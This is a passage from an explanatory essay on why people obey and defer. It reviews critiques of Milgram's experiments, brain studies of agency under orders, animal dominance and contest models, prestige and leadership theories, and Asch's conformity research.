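Grzyb and Doliński answer that a subordinate may take a superior's polite request as an order, as most employees do when a manager says "please". They also argue that the fourth prod broke a promise, since participants had been assured that they could withdraw at any time, and that being told they had no choice provoked them to rebel. This second argument fits Burger's replication well, because he told people several times that they could leave, but it fits Milgram's first experiment less well, because Milgram had promised only that they could keep the money whatever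 happened.

Participants heard the fourth prod only after resisting the other three, so it was tried on the people who were hardest to persuade. A fourth polite request might have failed just as badly. To compare orders with requests, researchers would need to give them to similar people at the same point in the session. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney reported in 2014 that appeals to science worked better than orders in an analogue of Milgram's experiment. Grzyb and Doliński object that the study took place online, and that nobody in it harmed anyone or faced real pressure from an authority.

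Reicher and his colleagues also asked people to read descriptions of the versions of Milgram's experiment and estimate how far participants in each would identify with the experimenter or with the learner. Obedience was higher in the versions where readers expected more identification with the experimenter. But Grzyb and Doliński point out that in the version that became Milgram's standard one, the social psychologists among the readers expected participants to identify more with the learner, yet 65% of participants obeyed fully. The expert readers also probably knew Milgram's results already, which makes the overall correlation less convincing.

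Participants seldom mentioned science. Jarrett (2017), in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous*, gives the figures from Hollander and Turowetz's study of interviews recorded straight after the sessions. Of the 46 obedient participants, 72% said that the learner was unharmed and just under 60% said that they had been following instructions. Fewer than a quarter mentioned the importance of the experiment, although the researchers interpreted that category as broadly as they could. Only six of the 91 people interviewed used the word "science" or "scientific". Haslam and Reicher had relied on a survey in which participants said they were glad to have helped, but the participants answered it weeks or months after Milgram had told them the real purpose of the research.

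Participants' behavior is also hard to reconcile with commitment to the study. Petrova reported that obedient participants let the memory test fall apart while they continued the shocks. Someone who cared about the science would presumably have tried to save the test.

The cause people think they are serving seems to make some difference. In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues told participants that they were helping either a "hard" science such as neuroscience or a "soft" one. According to Young (2024), in *Participants go further for 'hard' science studies*, people were willing to follow harmful instructions further for the hard science. They may have identified more with hard science, or they may have assumed that neuroscientists knew what they were doing. But in a shock study by Grzyb, Doliński and their colleagues, participants who were told it was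 a commercial marketing test obeyed as much as those who thought it was purely scientific.

Engaged followership requires a general social disposition to adopt the aims of a group and its leaders. That disposition may have evolved, but it isn't a disposition to obey. If the theory were right, many obedient participants would also not have been fully deferring, because on balance they would have agreed with what they were doing.

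### Fear of a confrontation

Some participants may have continued because stopping meant refusing the experimenter to his face. Milgram listed this among his binding factors. Refusal implied rejecting the experimenter's claim to competence, and participants feared appearing "arrogant, untoward, and rude". Milgram suggested that sceptical readers try greeting a respected older professor or priest by his first name, or even a nickname, and he expected most of them to be too nervous to do it.

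The philosopher Raphaël Künstler tested this by dividing the versions of Milgram's experiment according to whether a participant could stop without starting a direct clash with the experimenter. According to figures that Grzyb and Doliński cite from his paper *Stanley Milgram's Purloined Letter* (2024), an average of 11.25% of participants went to the end in versions where they could stop without a clash, compared with 54.61% in versions where they could not. The difference is statistically significant.

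However, the versions differed in more than the need for a clash. Teachers who chose the shock level themselves, for example, could spare the learner without an argument, but they also had no orders to go higher. A low rate there fits Milgram's theory as well as Künstler's. The version in which the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone is more useful, because the orders continued without the face-to-face pressure. Only 9 of 40 participants went to the end. Some participants gave weaker shocks than they reported to the experimenter, so they were willing to disobey him if they did not have to tell him.

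Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) reports that Doliński and Grzyb re-examined Milgram's results and found that people obeyed more when the experimenter was physically close and less when the learner was. This suggests that participants found it hard to disappoint or hurt whoever was near them, whatever that person's rank. Doliński and Grzyb describe the participant as torn between not wanting to harm the learner and not wanting to let down the experimenter.

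The account therefore needs only a general reluctance to offend people in person. Milgram thought the anxiety came from a long upbringing in respect for authority, although a dislike of open conflict could also be partly inborn. Either way, it would affect people dealing with equals as well as those dealing with superiors. But it must weaken when the superior is absent, so it cannot explain why many subordinates carry out orders for years with nobody watching.

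### Gradual commitment and accepted rules

Milgram asked participants to raise the shock 15 volts at a time, up to 450 volts, rather than to give a stranger 450 volts at once. In 1981 the psychologist Steven Gilbert argued that these small steps were an important reason for their obedience, since anyone who had accepted one step had little reason to refuse the next. Milgram had made a related argument about self-justification, that a man who stopped at 300 volts had to admit the earlier shocks had been wrong, while one who continued could keep believing they were acceptable.

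The small steps between shocks cannot be the whole explanation, because refusals bunched at a particular voltage. In Milgram's standard version, 14 of 40 participants refused to finish. Only one of them stopped before 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out, and six stopped immediately after it, according to Künstler (2024), in *Understanding the Actions of Milgram's Subjects in Terms of Anscombe's Conception*. The step from 150 to 165 volts was no bigger than the others, but the learner's demand gave the participant a reason to see the next shock as a different kind of act. The steps also cannot explain why obedience varied so much between versions. When two fellow teachers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 participants continued to the end, although the switches still went up by 15 volts.

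Künstler proposes that people obeyed because they were keeping to rules they had accepted. Before the first question, the experimenter explained that each wrong answer called for a shock 15 volts higher than the last. By agreeing, the participant took on an obligation that covered every switch on the machine. After that, the learner's mistakes triggered the shocks without further orders, and with the prods the experimenter refused to release the participant from his commitment. This would explain why one man gave every shock without being prodded in the version where teachers held the learner's hand to the plate.

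Künstler calls his approach a research programme that is still too imprecise to be a theory. Its main difficulty is that obedient participants always pressed the switch but broke many of the other rules. If they felt bound by the whole set, it is not clear why they followed this one so consistently. In the interviews, only about 10% of the obedient participants mentioned anything like a contract.

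Neither gradual commitment nor rule-following requires a disposition to obey. Gradual commitment requires only that people want their past conduct to look reasonable, which can keep them going even when no authority is present, as it does with gamblers. Rule-following depends on people keeping their word, a general social disposition that parents everywhere try hard to teach.

### Brain studies of people under orders

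The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and her colleagues have tested the agentic state more directly. Brigaglia (2026), in *Obedience and control*, says that Caspar's work with Patrick Haggard has given "new vigour" to Milgram's ideas. In their experiments, two volunteers take turns as agent and victim, and the shocks are real but only mildly painful. The agent watches the victim's hand twitch on a screen, and so knows that someone is getting hurt.

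To measure the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results, the researchers sound a short tone after each key press and the agent estimates the gap between the two. People tend to perceive the gap as shorter when they feel that they caused the result, an effect called temporal binding. In earlier experiments, participants judged the gap to be longer when an experimenter ordered them to act than when they chose freely, and they reported feeling less responsible. Brain recordings also showed less activity associated with mental conflict when people harmed someone on orders. These results suggest that orders change how people experience what they do, which Milgram had inferred mostly from interviews.

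A more recent experiment complicates this. Le and Caspar, in *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms* (2026), recruited 70 people in Ghent. Each agent received 96 instructions, 64 of them to give a shock. Agents underestimated the gap by about 108 milliseconds when they refused to give a shock, and by significantly less, about 77, when they obeyed an order to give one. When they obeyed an order not to give a shock, they underestimated it by about 100 milliseconds, which was not significantly different from refusing. If obeying put people into an agentic state, their sense of agency should have weakened whichever order they obeyed, but it weakened significantly only when they obeyed an order to give a shock. Too few people gave shocks against orders to show whether harm that nobody had ordered would have the same effect.

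Agents rated their own responsibility at an average of 71 out of 100, which is high for people who supposedly saw themselves as instruments. Similarly, when Milgram asked his participants to divide the responsibility between themselves, the experimenter and the learner, the obedient ones assigned only slightly more to the experimenter than to themselves. Grzyb and Doliński defend the agentic state by pointing out that people answered afterwards, when they had had time to blame themselves.

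Le and Caspar mainly set out to test engaged followership. They divided participants at the median score on a questionnaire about how closely they identified with the experimenter. On average, participants refused to give an ordered shock in 22.4% of trials, and the two groups did not differ (p = 0.78). The data favoured no difference by about 5 to 1. However, even the low group scored 4.46 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the experiment compared people who felt fairly close to the experimenter with people who felt very close. People might still disobey experimenters they actively dislike. An earlier study by Caspar's group had found a correlation between identification and obedience, but it disappeared when the researchers took other factors into account.

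None of these studies can separate inherited from learned obedience. Any difference between free and ordered actions must appear somewhere in the brain, whether it is inherited or learned, and the adults studied had all been to school, where they could have learned to obey. At most, the results show that something like Milgram's loss of responsibility occurs in a mild form.

### Twins and cultures

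Twin studies have generally found that authoritarian attitudes are partly heritable. Heritability is the proportion of the differences between people that is due to genetic differences. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, so researchers estimate heritability as h² = 2(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins.

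Those attitudes are somewhat related to obedience in the laboratory. In Le and Caspar's experiment, people who scored higher on right-wing authoritarianism refused fewer orders to harm (r = −0.42). The questionnaire also measures conventional views and hostility towards people who break with convention, so it is a rough guide to obedience. When Le and Caspar analysed several factors together, authoritarianism no longer predicted refusals, but the value people placed on authority and respect still did.

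Heritability is also the wrong measure of whether a disposition evolved. Genes are the reason people have two legs, but nearly all differences in the number of legs come from accidents and illness, so the heritability of leg number is close to zero. If evolution had given everyone the same readiness to obey, twin studies would find no heritability either. Partial heritability shows that genes contribute to differences in how people regard authority, but not that natural selection favoured obedience.

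Similar obedience in very different societies would be better evidence that deference to authority evolved. Milgram wrote that researchers who repeated his experiment in Princeton, Munich, Rome, South Africa and Australia found somewhat higher rates of obedience than he had. In Munich, David Mantell found that 85% of participants obeyed. But the researchers recruited people in different ways and worked in places with universities, employers and armies much like those in America. Milgram guessed that an Ashanti villager in West Africa submits to authority about as much as an American factory worker, though the villager knows his superiors personally, but he gave no measurements to support this.

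More recent comparisons suggest the setting has a large effect. In a study by Caspar's group, Rwandans living in Belgium refused harmful orders much more often than Rwandans tested in Rwanda, a gap of 1.16 standard deviations. People who emigrate may be more independent to begin with, but the gap is too large to ignore. Le and Caspar found no detectable differences between Belgians, other Europeans, Asians and Africans, but all their participants lived in or around the same Belgian city.

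## Submission to the dominant and deference to the skilled

The obedience experiments could not separate inherited deference from learned deference. Biologists, psychologists and anthropologists have looked for better evidence in animals, infants and small foraging societies. Most of them distinguish dominance, in which individuals submit to those who could hurt them, from prestige, the rank people gain when others willingly defer to their skill or knowledge.

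### How animals settle who gives way

At age ten, Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe began recording which hens in a chicken yard pecked which. Some could peck every other hen, and some were pecked by all of them. He published his account of this pecking order in 1922. Biologists have since found dominance hierarchies in nearly all animal societies, according to *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022).

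Under the biologist Carlos Drews's standard definition of dominance, when two animals meet repeatedly, one is dominant if it consistently wins their contests and the other yields by default instead of escalating. Dominance therefore belongs to a relationship, and a hen can dominate one neighbour while giving way to another. The hierarchy is the network of all these pairs, and it is usually orderly, so if A dominates B and B dominates C, A will probably dominate C.

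The habit of yielding spares both animals a lot of fighting. Thomsen (2011) notes in *Big and Mighty* that rivals across the animal kingdom typically make themselves look as large as possible until one gives in. The loser may then crouch, turn away or retreat, which lets it escape a beating. The winner has the food or place it wanted and would only risk injury by attacking further. The next time they meet, the loser can signal submission at the first threat, and neither has to fight.

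Strength only partly determines rank. Large male elephant seals tend to dominate smaller ones, but spotted hyenas inherit rank from their mothers. An animal that has lost one fight also becomes more likely to lose the next. Schjelderup-Ebbe thought that momentary courage or luck often decided which of two hens became dominant. Submission is therefore partly learned, and a submissive animal might have ranked higher if its early fights had gone differently.

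### When a contest is worth fighting

The first well-known model of animal contests, published by John Maynard Smith and George Price in 1973, assumed that the two rivals were equal. The biologist Geoff Parker had been watching male dung flies fight over females. In these fights, one male was usually plainly larger or already had the female. Parker recalls in *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* thinking that models had to include such differences. An animal that can tell it is weaker has a reason to give way without a fight.

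Suppose two animals want a piece of food worth V. If they fight, the winner gets V and the loser pays a cost C in injuries. An animal that retreats gets nothing and pays nothing. These are the payoffs in *Heuristics Facilitates the Evolution of Transitive Inference and Social Hierarchy*, which uses a version of the hawk-dove game, the standard model of such contests. For an animal with a chance p of winning, the average result of a fight is

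pV − (1 − p)C.

Fighting is better than retreating if this is greater than zero. That means pV must be greater than C − pC, so p(V + C) must be greater than C, and therefore

p > C/(V + C).

If the food is worth 4 and the harm from losing is 12, an animal gains from fighting on average only if its chance of winning is above 12/16, or 0.75. An animal with a 0.2 chance would get an average of 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 12 = −8.8, so it yields. Against a rival it has a 0.8 chance of beating, the same animal would get 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 12 = 0.8, so it challenges. In a fight between equals, each animal loses 4 on average.

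The animal follows the same rule in both encounters, and only its chances of winning have changed. Its behavior when weaker is therefore a poor guide to how it would behave if it grew stronger.

*Heuristics Facilitates the Evolution of Transitive Inference and Social Hierarchy* relates p to strength by p = 1/(1 + e^(−(x − y)/a)), where x and y are the fighting abilities of the animal and its rival, and a measures how much luck matters. The animal needs an advantage of about 1.1a to have a 0.75 chance of winning, so when luck matters little, a slight advantage is enough to make a challenge worthwhile.

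The calculation makes several simplifying assumptions, the first being that the animal knows its chances of winning. Real animals have to judge their chances, and *Game theory elucidates how competitive dynamics mediate animal social networks* models a drawback of doing so, which is that the opponent can start eating while the animal sizes it up. *The influence of experience on contest assessment strategies* explains that selection should favour animals that gather this information, but proposes that they may need several fights to become good at it.

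The calculation also assumes that the rival will fight back. If rivals often back down, a weak animal can gain by bluffing. In the hawk-dove game, two animals that both decline to fight share the food, so each gets V/2. With the same values for V and C, an animal with a 0.2 chance of winning does better by challenging only if its rival backs down more than about 81% of the time.

The stakes can vary too. A starving animal might value the food much more highly, but if it has a 0.2 chance of winning, it should fight only if the food is worth more than 48 to it. The model also treats each contest as a single event between two animals. In a real group, an animal that always retreats may go hungry, and one that fights may have allies.

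### Submission and dominance in people

Some of the earliest evidence in humans comes from infants, who tend to look longer at events they did not expect. Thomsen and her colleagues showed 16 infants aged 11 to 16 months a cartoon of a large block and a small block, each with an eye and a mouth. The blocks first crossed a platform one at a time, in opposite directions. Then both set out at once and bumped into each other three times in the middle. In one ending the small block bowed down and moved out of the way, and in the other the large block did. The infants looked for an average of 20 seconds when the large block gave way and 12 seconds when the small one did.

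The researchers then tested 64 infants of different ages. Eight-month-olds showed no reliable difference in looking time, and nine-month-olds showed a borderline one. Ten-month-olds looked for 21.7 seconds when the large block yielded and 14.4 when the small one did, and the gap was wider at 12 to 13 months. To check that the infants were not just attracted by a bigger moving object, the researchers showed others the same movements without a conflict. The difference disappeared both when a single block bowed on an empty platform and when one block bowed behind the other's back.

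Infants can also take allies into account. In *Infants infer third-party social dominance relationships*, infants aged 9 to 12 months expected a character to win a conflict only if members of its group could see what was happening.

An expectation that appears before infants can talk is good evidence that people are prepared to notice dominance. But the change between 8 and 10 months could come from maturation or experience, and by 10 months larger people have often taken things from infants. The infants were also only watching. Knowing that small individuals usually give way to large ones is useful whether a child intends to win or to yield, so the expectation doesn't show that infants are inclined to defer.

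Adults' displays of deference resemble those of animals. Thomsen points out that people place rulers on thrones above their subjects, kneel before gods and speak of leaders as "big" men. Humans and other animals may have inherited the link between size and rank from common ancestors, although people learn particular forms of deference, such as when to bow and how low. In *How do preschoolers and adults ascribe authority?*, preschoolers thought taller people had more authority. Height made no detectable difference to adults, who instead attributed more authority to someone who refused to help another person.

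People sometimes even choose dominant leaders. Laustsen, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural evidence that intergroup conflict heightens preferences for dominant leaders*, surveyed 5,008 people in 25 countries. They asked some to imagine their country at war, some to imagine it at peace, and the rest to imagine only that they were about to elect a leader. Participants then saw ten pairs of pictures. Each pair showed the same face, altered to look more dominant in one picture and less dominant in the other, and participants chose the one they preferred as leader.

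People chose the dominant face 54% of the time in the imagined war, 46% when the researchers gave no context and 42% in the peace condition. Even the war figure is only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. The gap between war and peace was statistically significant in 19 of the 25 countries, and no country showed a significant gap the other way. That consistency is some evidence for an evolved tendency, but most participants were students or online volunteers, who were probably better educated than their compatriots.

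A real war had a similarly small effect on the preference for dominant leaders. Laustsen, Mazepus and colleagues (2025), in *What traits do citizens value in leaders during war?*, surveyed 1,081 Ukrainians about two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Some described the leader they wanted at that moment, and the others described the leader they would want once peace returned. On a scale from 0 to 1, those thinking about the war rated competence at 0.89, warmth at 0.70 and dominance at 0.53. Their preference for dominance was only 0.033 higher than that of those who imagined peace.

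People who became angrier between the two survey rounds also came to want a more dominant leader, but people who became more frightened did not. This suggests that the angrier people wanted a leader to fight their enemies, not someone to submit to. Choosing a dominant ally differs from giving way to a dominant rival, even if both leave a dominant person in charge.

### Foragers who hold down would-be bosses

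Chimpanzees and other apes have marked hierarchies, as do most settled farming societies, but many nomadic hunter-gatherers are much more equal. To explain how this could be if humans have inborn tendencies to dominate and submit, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm proposed that the weaker members of a group act together against anyone who tries to take charge. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, according to a review of his book in American Scientist. Lecture notes on Boehm from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville give the guiding rule as "Dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated."

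Allies can change who should yield in a contest. A forager with a 0.2 chance of beating the strongest man in camp should yield if he is alone. If his friends join him and raise the chance to 0.8, he should challenge, and the strong man should back down. Groups often act well before there is a fight. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (Morgan, Watson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa insult the meat that a hunter brings home. Among the Aché of Paraguay, successful hunters leave their kill outside the camp for others to find.

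Researchers have recently questioned how equal forager societies usually were. Morgan and colleagues review evidence that some foraging peoples had leaders with real power, such as the captains of Inuit whale hunts. On the Pacific Northwest coast of North America, archaeologists have found elaborate burials and signs of slavery. Even in fairly equal groups, some people have more influence and more children than others. Today's foragers may also be unrepresentative of earlier ones, because they often live in harsh places and deal with farming neighbours, though researchers disagree about how much this matters.

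The evidence therefore does not show whether most human ancestors lived under bosses or stopped anyone from becoming one. If Boehm is even partly right, natural selection could have favoured a dislike of taking orders along with a readiness to yield to stronger rivals. The vigilance he describes is evidence that some people want to dominate, but not that the others want to be dominated, since they go to such lengths to prevent it.

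### Why learners defer to skilled people

In 2001, the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed that humans also evolved a peaceful route to high rank. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* (Brand and Mesoudi, 2019) summarises the theory. Humans depend unusually heavily on learning from one another, and a learner does best by copying the most skilled person available. The learner has to be near the expert, watch closely and ask questions, but the expert has little reason to put up with this, so learners offer deference in return for access.

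A newcomer may not know who is skilled, but can see whom other people watch and copy. Brand and Mesoudi describe an experiment in which children copied adults' food and object choices more when bystanders had watched those adults than when nobody had. In another, participants designing virtual tools preferred to copy the designs that their group had apparently viewed the most, although the researchers had made up the viewing times. Prestige is therefore partly self-reinforcing, since a person with many followers attracts more whether or not they have become more skilled.

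Dominance and prestige produce different behavior. A submissive animal usually keeps its distance from the dominant one, while a learner seeks out the person they admire and benefits from doing so. But a surgeon who defers to a hospital manager is not hoping to learn surgery from him. The theory of prestige predicts that deference will follow skill, so it does not easily explain why skilled people defer to less skilled superiors.

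### Leadership in exchange for respect

A group may need someone to decide when to move camp or how to surround a herd, even if that person has nothing to teach. Price and Van Vugt, in *The Service-for-Prestige Theory of Leader-Follower Relations*, extend the idea of prestige to this kind of leadership. They argue that leaders provide expertise and organisation, and followers give them respect, support and a larger share of the group's resources in return. They regard this as a form of reciprocal altruism, in which unrelated individuals make sacrifices to help one another because each gets something back.

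Price and Van Vugt argue that people evolved psychological adaptations for both following and leading. Every known society has some form of leadership, and among nomadic foragers it usually depends on achievement and persuasion. They quote an anthropologist's remark that "Nobody ever tells an Eskimo what to do", but that some people give better advice and so become leaders. Milgram argued that obedient groups outlived disorderly ones, whereas Price and Van Vugt's theory explains how an individual follower could benefit. A follower who shares in a successful hunt may leave more children than someone who refuses to cooperate and hunts alone.

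However, each follower would do better still by using the leader's services and leaving others to show the respect. If everyone did this, the leader would have no reason to go on leading. Followers could punish free riders, but punishing takes effort and may make enemies, so each would rather leave that to others too. Price and Van Vugt suggest that leaders might punish free riders themselves or reward followers who help, but they acknowledge that researchers do not agree on how evolution solved the problem. They have some evidence that disrespect has consequences for followers. Among the Shuar of the Ecuadorian Amazon, people who showed less respect to a popular leader received less respect themselves.

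The theory also explains how voluntary leadership becomes coercive. Suppose a leader's services are worth 5 to a follower, who gives up 3 in return and so gains 2. If a neighbouring band would offer a gain of 1, the follower stays. If the leader raised his demand to 5, the follower would gain nothing and would leave. But if hostile groups occupy all the surrounding land, so that leaving would make the follower 20 worse off, the leader can stop providing any service, demand 15, and still keep him. The follower's disposition is the same in both cases, but in the second he can no longer use the threat of leaving to make the leader provide services.

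Price and Van Vugt find this pattern in the historical record. Small nomadic bands can split up easily, and their members tend to dislike domineering leaders. On the Pacific Northwest coast, rivers full of salmon supported permanent villages of 500 to 800 people, surrounded by neighbours. Chiefs there were much more powerful, and slaves made up perhaps 7 to 15% of a typical community. The villages were also larger and needed more organising, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of how easily people could leave. Price and Van Vugt expect employers to become more coercive when workers cannot easily change jobs, but note that nobody seems to have tested this directly.

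The theory fits modern workplaces only in part. In most businesses, owners or boards appoint the managers, so Price and Van Vugt say that the exchange of service for freely given prestige is largely absent. One exception they cite is the manufacturer W. L. Gore, which lets employees nominate candidates for chief executive. Yet employees of ordinary companies still follow instructions. Either an evolved readiness to follow extends to appointed managers, or something else, such as pay, explains much of their compliance.

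### Measuring how strongly people follow the followed

Morgan and colleagues set out to measure how sensitive people are to prestige and to test whether natural selection could have produced that sensitivity. They began with a computer model of 400 individuals, who either thought of a new belief or copied someone else's. The chance of copying a given person depended on distance and on (1 + P)^s, where P is that person's prestige and s is prestige sensitivity. Prestige grows each time someone copies the person and then fades. At s = 0 it has no effect, and above 1, people with high prestige attract a disproportionate share of followers. When distance did not matter, the whole population ended up copying a single individual once s reached 1.5.

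The researchers then recruited 800 people online and put them into groups of ten. In each trial, participants saw 80 blue and yellow dots for one second and had to say which colour was more common. One colour always had 42 dots, and people were right about 65% of the time. After ten trials alone, they did 40 more in which they gave their own answer and then chose a group member whose answer would replace it. A table showed how often the group had copied each member so far, and each member's accuracy over the last one, three, five or ten trials, depending on the group. Participants earned more for correct answers.

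Their estimated prestige sensitivity was 2.76, with a 95% credible interval of 2.61 to 2.91. At that level, a member copied twice as often as another gets about 6.8 times (2^2.76) as much prestige-based influence. Influence within the groups was correspondingly unequal, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.47, where 0 means everyone has equal influence and 1 means one person has it all.

Participants relied more on prestige when they had little direct evidence of skill. They gave it 3.35 times as much weight as accuracy when the table showed accuracy on only one trial, but 0.40 times as much when it showed accuracy over ten trials. However, prestige was least reliable with only one trial, when groups gave a lot of it to several unskilled members and it had only a weak and uncertain relationship to skill.

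Morgan and colleagues also simulated the evolution of 2,000 individuals with inherited sensitivities to prestige and to accuracy. Individuals who copied more capable people had more offspring. After 5,000 generations, prestige sensitivity had settled at about 3, close to the figure for the human participants. However, the simulation predicted that individuals would always give prestige more weight than accuracy, whereas people did the reverse once they had good information about accuracy. To explain this difference, the researchers suggest that real prestige can reflect irrelevant things, which their simulation left out.

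They interpret the match in sensitivity as a sign that the trait is an evolved adaptation. The simulation shows that natural selection could produce such a trait. But selection and learning can both lead to whatever works well, and the participants had spent their lives learning how far to trust popularity. Evidence from young children or very different societies would help distinguish these explanations.

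A more important limit of the experiment for the study of deference is that participants had to copy someone in all 40 trials. The results therefore show whom people defer to when they must, but not how willing they are to defer. About a fifth of those recruited dropped out before the end, and the researchers discarded their data.

### Rank and knowledge in real groups

The participants in that experiment were anonymous strangers. Brand and Mesoudi studied 30 groups in Cornwall whose members already knew one another, including sports clubs, bands and chess clubs. Five people from each group took a 40-question general knowledge quiz alone, then discussed the questions and answered them again together. Each member voted privately for someone to represent the group in a bonus round that could win the group £500. They then rated one another for prestige, dominance, likeability and influence on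 the quiz.

Members who scored higher on the quiz were not rated higher for prestige or dominance. High ratings went to those who had influence in the discussion and those who already held a position such as team captain or administrator. Neither rating predicted who won the vote. Groups tended to choose the members with the best individual scores, although nobody had seen the scores. They had apparently worked out who knew the most by listening to one another.

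This could mean that prestige has little to do with skill, but Brand and Mesoudi think it more likely that prestige applies to particular fields. A person may earn respect in a rowing club for her rowing, which is no guide to whether she can guess the weight of a camel. The members still respected the captain but chose somebody else to do the quiz. That is encouraging evidence of good judgement, though they voted in secret and had money at stake. They might have voted differently if the captain had been watching or had asked to be chosen.

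### Cases that fit neither kind well

Trainees of a brilliant surgeon who humiliates junior staff stay near her to learn and avoid her when they can. A person can have both dominance and prestige, and Laustsen and colleagues cite a study of Ethiopian hunter-gatherers in which many male leaders had a reputation for both. Some researchers doubt that dominant people often rise very far without also providing benefits. Fear and respect for skill would still lead to different behavior if the surgeon lost her power to end careers. Trainees who were only afraid would leave, and those who valued her skill would stay. In practice, many people would have both motives and could not say how much each one mattered.

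Prestige theory has a harder time explaining an elder whom everyone respects but who has no particular skill. In the Cornish groups, older members got higher ratings for prestige. Brand and Mesoudi say this fits the idea that older people have valuable knowledge, but quiz scores did not predict prestige, and other studies have not found that age increases it. The elder may once have had a skill that is now useless, or people may respect him because others do. Both are compatible with prestige theory, since it allows people to rely on imperfect signs of skill. But if every kind of respect counts as a response to past or apparent skill, it is hard to imagine evidence against the theory.

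The most common case at work is an office-holder with neither strength nor special skill, such as a newly appointed manager. Employees have no reason to fear him physically, and they may know more than he does about every task he assigns, but he has legitimate authority. Defenders of the two-part scheme could say that the company lends him its power to punish, which is a kind of dominance, or its reputation, which is a kind of prestige. The captains and administrators in Cornwall scored higher on both, which fits this reply.

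Some animals also hold rank that does not come from their own strength. A young hyena's rank, for example, depends on its mother. But hyenas do not appoint successors or accept a stranger's rank because an outside authority has conferred it. People can recognise an office only if they understand that the position carries authority whoever holds it. Evolution may have made this easy to learn, but neither fear of the strong nor admiration for the skilled explains it.

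### Whether either tendency is a disposition to obey

Submission makes an individual give up something, such as food, a place or a mate, but a hen that steps aside does not then carry out the other hen's plans. People can use the same fear to make others work, as slave-owners did, but they must keep watching and be able to punish. If people submitted by weighing the likely outcome of a contest, Milgram's participants should have refused, since the experimenter could not punish them. An evolved alarm may have made them respond to his stern manner as if it were a threat, but this is a guess that the experiments did not test.

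People copy, listen to and help those they admire, but prestige does not give the admired person a right to command. *Infants distinguish between leaders and bullies* (Margoni, Baillargeon and Surian, 2018) separates prestige from legitimate power in this way. A famous chef's admirers may cook as he does and buy his books, but they are free to ignore him if he tells them to paint his fence. People who defer to prestige also keep using their own judgement, because they have to keep deciding whom to follow. Neither deference to prestige nor submission to dominance resembles Milgram's agentic state, in which a person stops feeling responsible for what he does on orders.

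Evolved followership, as Price and Van Vugt describe it, comes closer to deference to authority. Followers accept a leader's decisions about a shared task, and may take orders, even when they would have chosen differently, because acting together is worth more than getting their own way. But their deference is conditional. On this account, followers should prefer leaders they have chosen, turn against those who provide nothing, and leave when they can. Such a disposition would make people willing to serve under a competent hunt leader but give them little reason to obey a useless one.

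Margoni and colleagues have the most direct evidence that young children understand orders. They showed 21-month-olds cartoons of three characters playing with a ball. For some infants, a fourth character arrived and the three bowed to her and gave her the ball. For others, the newcomer hit each of the three on the head with a stick and took the ball. In both versions, she later announced that it was time for bed, and the three went into a house while she watched. After she left, they either stayed inside and closed their eyes or went back out.

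Infants who had seen the respected leader looked longer when the three went back out, which suggests they expected the three to keep obeying. Infants who had seen the bully looked about equally at both endings. If the bully stayed, infants expected the three to obey, and if the character had little or no power over the three, infants expected them to disobey. Each condition had only 16 infants, but the overall pattern matched the researchers' prediction.

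By 21 months, children seem to expect people to follow a respected figure's order even when she is out of sight, as organisations require. The cartoon could not show whether infants saw the leader as someone the others admired or someone entitled to give them orders. Like Thomsen's, it measured only what infants expected of others. The infants had also had plenty of opportunity to learn that people obey a leader, since adults had always decided when they went to bed.

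## Conformity and the wish for approval

Submission, prestige and followership all involve someone of higher rank, but people also go along with their equals, even when nobody asks them to. This conformity could support deference in an organisation, since a newcomer who sees everyone else following the manager's instructions will probably follow them too.

### Judging lines in front of a group

The psychologist Solomon Asch ran the best-known experiments on conformity. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) describes gathering seven to nine male students in a classroom for what he called an experiment in visual judgement. He showed them a card with one vertical line and another card with three, and asked which of the three was the same length as the first. They called out their answers in turn. Only one was a real participant, and he answered after nearly everyone else. The others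 worked for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all chose the same wrong line, which was off by at least three-quarters of an inch.

People who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 participants who faced a majority gave its wrong answer in 36.8% of the trials where it erred. About a quarter never went along with the error, while a few did nearly every time. Textbooks tend to stress conformity. The British Psychological Society describes a review of 20 textbooks, of which 16 mentioned that 75% of participants followed the majority at least once and none mentioned that 95% defied it at least once.

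Asch also varied the number of opponents. Participants gave wrong answers 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. Larger majorities added little, and with 15 opponents the error rate was 31.2%.

Bond and Smith's *Culture and Conformity* (1996) combined 133 line-judgement experiments from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants. On average, participants conformed on 29% of the trials where the majority was wrong. The closest copies of Asch's procedure gave 25%, so his own figure was on the high side. Conformity was higher in countries whose people put more weight on the group than on the individual. In the American studies, it had declined since the 1950s.

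Franzen and Mader, in *The power of social influence* (2023), tested 210 people on the campus of the University of Bern, with five confederates in each group. When the confederates gave a wrong answer, participants also answered wrongly 33% of the time. In another group, who earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer, the rate was still 25%. The researchers then asked political questions. When the confederates said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the confederates said they should not. Across five such questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. Participants answered aloud, so the experiment can't show whether they had changed their minds.

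### Being right and being accepted

A majority's answer is evidence, so if seven people with normal eyesight say that two lines match, a person who disagrees should wonder whether he has misunderstood the task. But he might also go along with them to avoid looking foolish, even if he is sure they are wrong. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard used the term "informational influence" for treating other people's answers as evidence, and "normative influence" for going along with what others expect.

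Asch's participants gave different reasons for yielding to the majority. Some quickly decided that they were wrong and the majority was right. Some saw the lines correctly but could not bear to stand out. Others yielded so as "not to spoil your results", a motive closer to deference to the experimenter than to conformity. Their accounts are a weak guide, though, because everyone who yielded underestimated how often he had done so.

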